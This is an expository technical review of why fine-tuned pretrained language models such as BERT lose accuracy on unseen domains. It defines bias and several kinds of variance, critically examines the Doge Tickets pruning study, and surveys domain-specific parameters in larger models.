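# Out-of-domain generalization of pretrained language models and the role of learning variance

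## What bias, variance and an unseen domain are

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. Developers often follow this pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which they train the model on labeled examples of a particular task, such as deciding whether a product review is favorable. Many experiments on this subject use BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its base version has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its large version has about 340 million.

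Fine-tuned models tend to do well on new examples that resemble their training data and worse on other text. For example, a classifier fine-tuned on reviews of gift cards and digital music may do poorly on reviews of laboratory equipment. One statistical explanation is that a model with very many parameters has low *bias*, because it can fit almost any pattern, but high *variance*, because the pattern it learns depends on chance events in training. Those events matter most on kinds of text that were missing from the training data. Judging this explanation requires clear definitions, because researchers use "variance" for at least four different quantities and use "domain" very loosely.

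### Domains, seen and unseen

Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, formally define a domain as a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution $P(X)$ over them, and a task as a set of labels together with the rule $P(Y|X)$ that links inputs to labels. If $P(X)$ changes while the rule stays the same, the change is a covariate shift. For example, reviews of software and reviews of hand cream use different words, but "I want my money back" is a complaint in both. Real shifts rarely leave the rule completely unchanged. The word "unpredictable" is praise when it describes a film's plot but criticism when it describes a car's steering.

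In practice, a domain is whatever a dataset's compilers labeled as one. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls the word overloaded because it covers topic, genre, style, medium and the demographics of the writers. Ramponi and Plank point out that the Penn Treebank, which the field almost always treats as newswire, also contains reviews and some prose. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), agreement between human annotators ranged from 0.53 to 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

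Here, a domain is a kind of text with its own source, topic or style. *Doge Tickets* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses two typical kinds, Amazon product categories and the genres of MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that the model must classify by whether one sentence follows from the other. Nobody controls how far apart such domains are, so a three-point drop between product categories is not the same finding as a three-point drop between genres.

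A domain that is missing from a model's fine-tuning data can still be present in its pretraining data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) separates studies by where the shift occurs, and one possible place is between the pretraining data and the test data. BERT's pretraining text included thousands of books, so it can have seen fiction even if its fine-tuning data contains none. Below, out-of-domain accuracy means accuracy on domains absent from the task's own training data, whether or not they appeared in pretraining. For models pretrained on much of the web, hardly any kind of English prose is absent from the pretraining data.

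Out-of-domain generalization differs from domain adaptation, in which the developer has examples from the target domain. A few of these examples are labeled in supervised adaptation, and none are in unsupervised adaptation. Someone who wants a classifier for software reviews and has ten thousand unlabeled ones can adapt a model to them, but someone who releases a classifier without knowing who will use it can't. Two surveys, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) and *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), call the setting without target examples "domain generalization", whereas Ramponi and Plank use that phrase for building one system that handles several *known* targets. Access to target examples matters a good deal for variance, because a developer with labeled ones can train several models and keep the one that does best on them. Without labeled target examples,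 the developer can't tell which of the models that tie on familiar text will do best on the target domain.

### Over-parameterization

*A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) calls a model over-parameterized if it is complex enough to fit its training data exactly, including the noise, and training achieves that fit. For linear models, this usually means having more parameters than training examples. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible.

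Fine-tuning normally takes place far beyond it. In *Doge Tickets*, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on 5,400 reviews from each of four product categories, or roughly 5,000 parameters per example. Dar and colleagues do not treat the pretraining of large language models as a standard case of over-parameterization, because the model often passes over its huge corpus only once or a few times and need not come near zero loss. Explanations of BERT's failures by over-parameterization are therefore best supported for the fine-tuning stage. In that stage, many parameter settings fit the examples equally well, and the examples do not determine which one training reaches. Consistent with this, *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) reports that fine-tuned models with the same training loss differ noticeably in test performance.

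### Splitting the squared error

Let $x$ be a text and $y$ its label written as a number, say 1 for a favorable review and 0 for an unfavorable one. Annotators disagree about some texts, so $y$ is partly random; call its average for a given text $\bar y(x)$. Training yields parameters $\theta$ and a prediction $h_\theta(x)$. Since training involves chance, $\theta$ is random too, and $\bar h(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[h_\theta(x)]$ is the average prediction over all possible training runs. The error of one run on one text is then a sum of three differences:

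$$y-h_\theta(x)=\big[y-\bar y(x)\big]+\big[\bar y(x)-\bar h(x)\big]+\big[\bar h(x)-h_\theta(x)\big].$$

Squaring the sum gives three squares and three cross products. On averaging over labels and runs, the cross products vanish. The difference $y-\bar y$ averages to zero whatever the model predicts, because the label of a new test text does not depend on the training run. The difference $\bar h-h_\theta$ averages to zero over runs by the definition of $\bar h$. And $\bar y-\bar h$ is a constant for any given text. What remains is

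$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-h_\theta(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar y(x))^2\big]}_{\text{label noise}}+\underbrace{\big(\bar y(x)-\bar h(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(h_\theta(x)-\bar h(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Squared bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. Averaging each term over a domain's texts gives the squared bias and variance for that domain. The derivation holds even when the test texts and training texts come from different sources, so a single set of training runs has a separate squared bias and variance for the training domain and for each domain outside it.

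Applying the formula raises two complications, the first of which is noise. Researchers seldom know $\bar y(x)$, so they compare the average prediction with the label in the dataset, as Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) did in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) define squared bias that way from the start in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. This counts label noise as bias, so if annotators disagree more on the new domain than on the old one, bias will seem to have grown even if the models are no worse.

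The other complication is that the usual classification losses do not divide into bias and variance as neatly as squared error does. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, get round this by treating the error rate as a squared error. Let $c$ be 1 when a prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then $1-c=(1-c)^2$, which is the squared error with a target of 1. They also use $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

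To illustrate the second loss, suppose for simplicity that there are only three training runs, and that they give the following probabilities to the correct label of one text.

| Text | Run probabilities | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In domain | 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.010 |
| Out of domain, runs scatter | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.107 | 0.357 |
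| Out of domain, runs agree | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average prediction is equally poor on both out-of-domain texts, but an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several trained models, would help on only one of them. It would predict 0.5 for both, which removes 0.107 of error on the text where the runs scatter and none on the text where they agree. Even on the scattered text, squared bias makes up about 69% of the extra error compared with the in-domain text, so wide disagreement between runs does not show that variance is the larger part of the problem.

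When the runs are only a few of many possible ones, the unbiased estimate of variance divides by one less than the number of runs. Yang, Yu and colleagues subtract that estimate from the total error to get squared bias. For the scattered text, this gives a variance of 0.16 and a squared bias of about 0.197, compared with 0.107 and 0.25 in the table. Three runs are very few for deciding how much of the error is bias and how much is variance.

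### What the average runs over

The average $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ can be taken over different sources of randomness in training, and the symbol doesn't show which. One source is the training sample, since a different draw of reviews would have given a different model. Others are the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so normally only the initial weights of a small new output layer vary, but pretraining had its own random initial weights and data order.

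The law of total variance separates such sources. Neal and colleagues apply it to the training sample $S$ and the randomness of optimization $O$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_\theta(x))=\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_O(h_\theta(x)\,|\,S)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_O[h_\theta(x)\,|\,S]\big).$$

$\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{Var}_O]$ is the average variance among runs that share a training sample. $\mathrm{Var}_S(\mathbb{E}_O)$ is the variance between samples after averaging over everything else. As in the earlier proof, we split each run's deviation from the overall average into two parts, the run's deviation from its own sample's average and that average's deviation from the overall one, and the cross term again averages to zero.

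For language models, it is more useful to divide variance by training stage. Zhong and colleagues pretrained each of five sizes of BERT ten times and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times. Fine-tuning variance is the average scatter among models that share a pretraining run, and pretraining variance is the scatter between pretraining runs after fine-tuning is averaged out. Few groups can afford this many pretraining runs, though *PolyPythias* (2025) has since released ten at each of five model sizes. An experiment that starts from one downloaded checkpoint and changes only the fine-tuning seed, the number that fixes the random choices, cannot measure pretraining variance. If it also keeps the same training examples, it cannot measure the variance due to sampling them.

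The law of total variance treats the two sources of variance asymmetrically. Some variance comes from the interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning, as when a fine-tuning data order does harm only in combination with a particular pretraining run, and the law attributes all of it to the inner source, here fine-tuning. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) offers a symmetric alternative that gives such interactions their own terms.

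### Four quantities called variance

| Name | What someone measures | What it varies over |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variance, or learning variance | The prediction for one text | Separately trained models |
| Variance of overall accuracy | The score on a whole test set | Separately trained models |
| Cross-domain variance | Any quantity in one trained model | Domains |
| Sampling variance | The answer to one question | Repeated queries to one fixed model |

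The variance in the decomposition above is only run-to-run variance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on its development set. They then tested the copies on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so the best and worst copies must have disagreed on at least 66.2% of them.

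Overall accuracy can hide such differences. Zhong and colleagues found that two BERT-base models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds disagree on about 8% of MNLI predictions, while the standard deviation of overall accuracy is 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Examples that only one run gets right are largely offset by examples that only the other gets right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) shows that if errors on different examples are independent across runs, the variance of accuracy on $n$ examples is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get example $i$ wrong. If $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ averages 0.05 over 10,000 examples, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.22 points. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that individual predictions are stable. The subject-object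 pairs behave differently because they all pose the same problem, so a run tends to get them right or wrong together and the differences between runs don't cancel out.

Statistics in this literature can be mislabeled, too. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, pairs of runs agreed on 94.78% of predictions. The paper also reports a "variance" of accuracy of 0.24, but this is a standard deviation, because the formula includes a square root.

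Cross-domain variance is measured within a single training run. In *Doge Tickets*, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the loss of a fine-tuned BERT responds to masking each component, then computed how much that score varies across training domains. A component that matters for music reviews but hardly at all for gift cards has high variance. If every training run reproduced the same specialized components, and so the same predictions, run-to-run variance would be zero even though cross-domain variance was high.

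Sampling variance arises when a model generates its answers with some randomness. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, keep the model fixed, collect at least 30 answers to each question, and say that this departs from the classical usage. In one of their examples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also applies the law of total variance here, to separate the variation among answers to one question from differences in difficulty between questions.

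The share of error that counts as variance also depends on the formula. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version for cross-entropy loss, in which a normalized geometric mean replaces the ordinary average. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that when each answer is a single choice, this mean gives almost all the probability to the most common answer. If that answer is correct, there is almost no bias, and nearly all the error counts as variance. For a two-option question that a model gets right in 60% of attempts, variance makes up 60% of the error under the squared-error formula and nearly all of it under the cross-entropy formula.

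### The classical expectation

For most of its history, the decomposition came with the belief that larger models have higher variance. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat, who brought it into machine learning in 1992, wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance", and that adding hidden units to a neural network lowers bias and raises variance. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the idea back to at least 1952 in statistics and finds it in most standard textbooks.

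A larger family of functions contains closer approximations to the truth, which lowers bias. It also contains more functions that fit the quirks of one particular sample, so the fitted function changes more from one sample to the next, which raises variance. In linear regression with $p$ parameters, $n$ examples and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is exactly $\sigma^2p/n$, which grows linearly with $p$. Because bias falls and variance rises as the family grows, the test error follows a U-shaped curve, and the best model is of intermediate size.

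That formula holds only up to the interpolation threshold, and a fine-tuned BERT is thousands of times past it. Neal notes that the classical bounds on error grow with the number of parameters, but these are upper bounds, so they don't show that the variance itself is high. If the classical belief holds for language models, larger pretrained models should have lower squared bias on an unseen domain, while their separately trained copies should differ more in their predictions. This needs to be tested. Neal and colleagues had already found that variance falls along with bias in wide networks, but their test data came from the same source as the training data.

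## The claim that learning variance limits accuracy, and the BERT pruning study behind it

In *Doge Tickets*, Yang and colleagues use learning variance to explain why pretrained language models lose accuracy on unseen domains. Over-parameterization gives a model such as BERT low bias, but "the huge learning capacity of LMs can also lead to large learning variance". They expect this variance to appear in a fine-tuned model as *domain-specific* parameters, which matter for some domains and hardly at all for others, and they attribute the lost accuracy to these parameters. If they are right, a model should do better on unseen domains when it keeps only its *domain-general* parameters, which matter about equally in all domains. They tested this by pruning (removing parts of) BERT.

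The BERT pruning study does not define learning variance or measure it by comparing training runs. It cites two earlier works to support its claim that learning variance limits accuracy, but neither studies language models.

### What the two cited works show

Yang and colleagues cite the 2017 conference version of *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* by Duchi and Namkoong (2016) for the statement that language models have large learning variance. In that paper, "variance" means how much the loss of one fixed model differs from example to example, which is different from the four quantities defined earlier. A classifier that is right about most reviews but badly wrong about a few has high variance of this kind, even if every training run would produce the same classifier.

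Training normally minimizes the average loss on a sample. Duchi and Namkoong start from known bounds on how far this average can fall below the true expected loss. The main term in these bounds is proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/n}$ for $n$ examples, so it makes sense to minimize the average loss plus a multiple of that term. Unfortunately, the sum is usually not convex, which makes it hard to minimize. They instead minimize the worst weighted average of the losses, over all weights $p_i$ that stay close to equal in the sense that $\frac12\sum_i(np_i-1)^2\le\rho$. If the losses vary enough, this worst case is exactly

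$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the mean of the losses and $s^2$ is their variance.

For example, suppose that a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90 examples and 1.1 on ten others. The mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.09, so with $\rho=2$ the worst weighted average is 0.26, which raises the weight of each high-loss example from 0.010 to 0.016. A second model, with a loss of 0.22 on every example, has a higher mean but no variance, so its worst weighted average is also 0.22. The robust method would therefore favor the second model, although ordinary training would favor the first for its lower mean.

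In practice the method mainly helped with rare classes. On the task of predicting whether an HIV enzyme cuts a protein, it lowered the error rate on the rarer class from 18.8% to 14.7% and raised it on the common class from 3.2% to 3.3%. The classifiers were logistic, and their training and test examples came from the same dataset. Duchi and Namkoong compared repeated training runs in one simulation with 50 parameters, where their method made the expected loss vary less between training samples. They describe that setting as favorable to the method, and they did not vary the number of parameters. Their work therefore offers a way to reduce one kind of variance, but no evidence that large networks have much of it or that it matters more on unseen domains.

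The other cited work is closer to the subject. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study when a model that works on its training domains will also work on a larger set of domains. A feature $\phi$ is a number that the model computes from an input. They define its *variation* over a set of domains $\mathcal E$ as

$$\mathcal V(\phi,\mathcal E)=\max_y\,\sup_{e,e'\in\mathcal E}\mathrm{dist}\big(P(\phi^e|y),\,P(\phi^{e'}|y)\big),$$

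the largest difference between two domains in how the feature is distributed among inputs with the same label. A count of exclamation marks would have high variation if people who liked their gift cards used many and people who liked their laboratory scales used none.

A feature that varies little across the training domains can still fail on other domains. Suppose that every training image of the digit 0 has a red background and every training image of the digit 1 has a blue one, and that the colors are swapped everywhere else. Background color is then stable across the training domains but gives the wrong answer on all the others. Ye and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming an *expansion function* $s$ such that any sufficiently informative feature with variation $v$ on the training domains has variation of at most $s(v)$ on all domains, where $s(v)$ shrinks to zero as $v$ does. For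 models with a linear last layer, they prove that the worst-domain loss then rises by at most a constant times $s(\mathcal V)$, where $\mathcal V$ is the largest variation of any normalized weighted combination of the model's features. They also construct problems in which the rise is at least proportional to $s(\mathcal V)$.

These theorems give a good reason to avoid features that vary between domains. But they concern a single given model and its exact expected losses, so they do not address variance between training runs. Ye and colleagues also do not claim that over-parameterization increases variation. Their experiments used ResNet-50, an image network. For each choice of unseen domain, they trained 200 models and used only the training domains to pick the one with the highest validation accuracy minus a multiple of its variation. On three image collections, this gave 0.6 to 1.7 points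 more accuracy on unseen domains than picking by validation accuracy alone.

### Earlier work on pruning BERT

The pruning method comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. They suggested that a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can match the whole network when trained on its own. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reports such subnetworks in BERT. With 70% of its weights removed, BERT-base scored 82.6% on MNLI, compared with 82.4% for the full model.

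In *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021) found that light pruning can improve BERT. Removing about 13% of BERT-base's weights raised its average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 82.8 to 83.7, but heavier pruning lowered it again. Their explanation is that removing the least important parts lowers variance and leaves bias unchanged, while further pruning raises bias by more than it lowers variance. They treat the high variance of large models as well understood and cite a 2001 statistics textbook for the bias-variance tradeoff.

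Liang and colleagues did measure how much overall accuracy varied between fine-tuning runs on familiar kinds of text. Over five seeds, pruning reduced the standard deviation of BERT-large's score from 1.17 to 0.72 points on RTE, a small entailment task, and from 0.61 to 0.20 on MRPC, a paraphrase task. Five seeds are few for estimating a standard deviation. If scores are roughly normal, chance alone would reduce it by a factor of 2.5 or more in one comparison out of twenty, and only MRPC's reduction is that large. Still, the standard deviation fell on all five tasks they checked. The gains in accuracy were also largest where training data was scarce (3.3 points on RTE, which has 2,500 examples, but 0.4 on a question-matching task with 364,000), as one would expect if pruning reduces variance. Liang and colleagues therefore have some direct evidence for the explanation on familiar text. Yang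 and colleagues extended the explanation to unseen domains.

### How Yang and colleagues chose what to prune

In a pilot for the BERT pruning study, researchers fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews, fed it reviews from three of the training categories, and counted how often sampled neurons were active. They looked only at the special token at the start of each text and counted a neuron as active if its value was above −2. Some neurons were active much more often for one category than for the others, while some were active about equally often for all three.

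Yang and colleagues call the domain-specific share "a large portion" but give no figure. They also don't compare it with the differences between two random halves of a single category. And they don't check whether a second fine-tuning run produces the same specialized neurons, a check that would connect the pilot study to run-to-run variance. Activity is also an imperfect guide to importance. *What Gets Activated* (2026), a study of larger models, distinguishes components that are active mainly in one domain from components that change the results in that domain when disturbed.

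For the pruning itself, Yang and colleagues removed larger units: whole attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. BERT-base has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and one feed-forward block, which processes each word's representation separately. This makes 156 units in all. Each feed-forward block contains 3,072 neurons, so it can easily hold both domain-specific and domain-general ones. Yang and colleagues say they believe the pattern from the pilot study carries over to these larger units.

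To score a unit, they multiply its output by a mask $\xi$, set to 1, and compute how sensitive the loss $\mathcal L$ is to that mask. The *expressive score*, which Liang and colleagues also used, is the average absolute gradient:

$$I=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x,y)}{\partial\xi}\right|.$$

A high score means that turning the unit down slightly would change the loss a lot. It is only an estimate of what removing the unit would do, because removal takes $\xi$ all the way from 1 to 0. The *domain-general score* uses the expressive score $I_d$ in each training domain $d$ and subtracts a penalty for differences between domains:

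$$I'=\mathbb E_d[I_d]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_d[I_d].$$

Suppose one head scores 0.1 in all four training domains, while another scores 0.6 in one domain and 0.2 in the other three. Ordinary pruning removes the steady head first because its mean score is lower (0.1 versus 0.3). But the uneven head has a variance of 0.03, so with $\lambda=10$ its domain-general score is zero and it is removed first. Yang and colleagues tested $\lambda$ at 0, 10, 50 and 100 on one set of Amazon categories. As $\lambda$ increased, accuracy rose and then fell.

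In the BERT pruning study, researchers scored the units of a fine-tuned model, removed those with the lowest scores, reset the remaining parameters to their pretrained values (called rewinding), and fine-tuned again. They did this at 25 levels of sparsity, the share of the model that pruning removes.

### Results on unseen domains

The Amazon data covers seven product categories. Yang and colleagues trained on four and tested on the other three, and repeated this with three random divisions of the categories. The task was to classify reviews as positive, neutral or negative, as defined by their star ratings. For MNLI, they trained on five genres, including fiction and telephone conversations, and tested on five others. For OntoNotes, where the task is to find and classify names, they trained on four genres, including newswire, and tested on telephone conversations and web text.

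The study compared domain-general pruning with ordinary pruning by expressive score, random pruning, and invariant risk minimization, a training method that looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Results are in percent, using F1 for OntoNotes and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Method | Amazon A | Amazon B | Amazon C | MNLI | OntoNotes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
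| BERT-base, unpruned | 69.8 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 84.8 | 57.2 | 70.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.4 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 84.3 | 56.3 | 70.8 |
| Random pruning | 71.4 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.6 | 57.9 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary pruning | 70.9 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 84.8 | 57.9 | 71.7 |
| Domain-general pruning | 71.7 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 85.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 |

Domain-general pruning has the highest score in every column and gains 1.4 points on average. The Amazon divisions make up three-fifths of that average, and they use the same seven categories, so they are not independent tests. On MNLI the gain is only 0.2 points. Yang and colleagues suspected that MNLI's five training genres were already varied enough to help BERT generalize, so they repeated the experiment with fewer genres.

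| Training genres | BERT-base | Ordinary pruning | Domain-general pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.6 |

The gain from domain-general pruning grows to 0.6 points with three genres, as predicted. But each dropped genre also removes about 78,500 training examples, and Liang and colleagues had found that pruning helps more when data is scarce, even without a change of domain. Unpruned BERT scores 1.8 points lower with three genres than with five, a drop three times as large as the gain from pruning.

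### Whether lower variance explains the gains

The domain-general score penalizes variance across domains, not variance between runs, so pruning by it could improve accuracy without reducing learning variance. For instance, if every fine-tuning run relied on the same misleading head, removing that head would reduce squared bias. Showing that pruning reduces learning variance would require fine-tuning many pruned and many unpruned copies and comparing how much their predictions vary on each text from the unseen domains. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

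Without repeated runs, the smaller gains are also hard to tell from chance. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* reports a spread of ±0.5 points for full BERT-base on MNLI, which is larger than the 0.2-point gain from domain-general pruning on MNLI with all five genres.

Random pruning is a bigger problem for the explanation. It removes domain-general units as readily as domain-specific ones, yet it produced 0.7 of the 1.4 points and did better than ordinary pruning on Amazon A. Liang and colleagues also found that random pruning lowered BERT's accuracy on familiar text at every stage, which weakens the possible reply that removing any surplus parameters lowers variance.

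The choice of sparsity may account for much of the gain from random pruning. According to its caption, the main results table lists the sparsity at which each method was found "to achieve best out-of-domain generalization among all sparsity levels". This suggests that Yang and colleagues chose the sparsity using accuracy on the test domains, although they chose training checkpoints using development data from the training domains. If the scores of 25 equally good models have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score will on average be about 0.6 points above the mean. Unpruned BERT has only one sparsity level, so its score gets no such boost.

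Comparing the kinds of pruning with each other is fairer than comparing them with unpruned BERT, if each went through the same 25 levels. Domain-general pruning beats random pruning by 0.8 points and ordinary pruning by 0.5. It beats ordinary pruning on all five datasets, which would happen one time in 32 if the two were equally good and the datasets were independent. However, it has an extra setting, $\lambda$, which may have allowed more tries. The penalty on cross-domain variance probably helps a little, but the evidence is a half-point difference between single runs.

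BERT-large also outperformed BERT-base on Amazon A, the only dataset for which Yang and colleagues report the larger model, scoring 73.1% without pruning compared with 69.8%. Tripling the number of parameters added 3.3 points, while domain-general pruning of BERT-base added 1.9. A larger model might have higher variance and still win because its bias is much lower, so a single comparison isn't conclusive (later sections compare many more sizes). But it is evidence against the idea that surplus parameters are the main obstacle on unseen domains. Pruning also helped BERT-large less, adding 1.2 points, although the larger model should have more variance to remove.

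### Domain-specific parameters in larger models

Researchers have since looked for domain-specific parameters in much larger models, often to shrink the models. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025), for example, has the opposite aim to *Doge Tickets*. It removes the neurons that are irrelevant to a chosen language, domain or task, leaving a specialist model. *DRPruning* (2024) uses robust optimization, the approach that Duchi and Namkoong studied, to keep pruning from hurting some domains much more than others.

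Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the idea in a large model, in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They pruned DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts (256 in DeepSeek-R1), and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. They ranked the experts in each layer by how heavily the router used them for mathematics, code and science, and removed those that were in the top half for one domain but not for either of the others.

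| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME24) | Science (GPQA) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Specific to mathematics | 67.33 | 69.19 | 65.27 |
| Specific to science | 79.33 | 59.09 | 61.07 |
| Specific to code | 78.67 | 71.72 | 55.68 |

Each removal lowered scores in the experts' own domain by 7 to 12 points, so this model does have domain-specific experts, and they matter in that domain. If they also did harm elsewhere, removing them should raise the other scores. Of the six other scores, four rose and two fell, for an average gain of 0.4 points. The largest rise, 2.25 points on AIME24, is less than the value of one of that test's 30 problems. Dong and colleagues conclude that these experts are redundant in other domains, which is different from being harmful there. They did not retrain the model after this pruning, so their experiment does not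 exactly repeat the BERT one.

How specialized a model's parameters look depends on how different the domains are. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) examined three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They computed how each neuron's activity was divided among four domains, where an even split would give each domain 25%. When the domains were broad school and university subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60% for any domain. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, about 1% did. Masking the 2% of neurons most tilted toward one subject hurt performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others, whereas for languages and code the ratio was at least 37. The researchers attribute the difference to vocabulary, because Chinese and English texts share few tokens, while biology and physics questions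 share many. If they are right, Amazon product categories should produce little specialization, since the text is all in English and uses similar words. They studied only instruction-tuned models, and they say that finer divisions of subjects might reveal more structure.

Studies of mixture-of-experts models also find both shared and specialized parts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that are active together regardless of domain. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), most experts serve several domains, but the router tends to send a domain's tokens to experts with a disproportionate share of the neurons specialized for that domain. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026), a model pruned using one translation dataset retained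 its performance about as well on text from quite different domains, which suggests that the experts needed for translation are largely domain-general.

There is also no clear evidence that specialization increases with size. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) looks at neurons whose activity predicts when a model will make something up. Predictors from one domain worked less well in others. Among the five models, this drop was smallest in the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, and greatest in one with 3.8 billion. The range of sizes is narrow, and the models also differ in training data and design.

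The clearest specialization is by kind of task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks that involve language or formal, social or physical reasoning. They identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task and replaced their activity. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5 points on tasks of a different kind. The six models also closely matched in which tasks share neurons, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. Because this specialization recurs across six models, it is unlikely to be an accident of any one training run. If it reduces accuracy on unseen domains, most of that loss should be squared bias.

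## How inputs from a new domain expose differences between trained models

Learning variance can reduce accuracy on unseen domains only if models trained in the same way disagree there even though they agree on familiar text. Linear regression shows how this can happen, because one can calculate exactly which part of the model is determined by training and which part is left to chance. Neal and colleagues did this calculation for over-parameterized models. In their analysis, the variance between training runs comes from the initial weights and the noise in the training labels.

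### Directions that training leaves alone

Suppose that each label is a weighted sum of an input's features plus noise, $y=\theta^\top x+\epsilon$, where the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The model has one weight for each of $N$ features and learns from $m<N$ examples. Let the training inputs be the rows of a matrix $X$ and let $Y$ hold their labels. Gradient descent moves the weights $w$ in small steps against the gradient of the squared error, which is

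$$\nabla_w\lVert Xw-Y\rVert^2=2X^\top(Xw-Y).$$

Multiplying by $X^\top$ produces a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every step therefore lies in their span, the set of all such sums, and no step changes the part of the weights that is perpendicular to it. Write $P_\perp$ for projection onto the perpendicular directions. Training that starts at $w_0$ then ends at

$$\hat w=P_\perp w_0+\Sigma^+X^\top Y,\qquad \Sigma=X^\top X,$$

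where the pseudoinverse $\Sigma^+$ inverts $\Sigma$ in the spanned directions and is zero in the others. The first part of $\hat w$ depends only on the starting point and the second only on the data.

Neal and colleagues draw each initial weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. The initial weights are independent of the label noise, so the two contributions to the variance of a prediction $h(x)=\hat w^\top x$ simply add:

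$$\mathrm{Var}(h(x))=\frac1N\lVert P_\perp x\rVert^2+\sigma^2\,x^\top\Sigma^+x.$$

The first term is the variance of one initial weight times the squared length of the input's unspanned part. (If the initial weights had variance $\tau^2$, the factor would be $\tau^2$ instead of $1/N$.) This term is exactly zero for the training inputs, so runs agree on them however much their initial weights differ. Those differences can affect predictions only on inputs that have an unspanned part.

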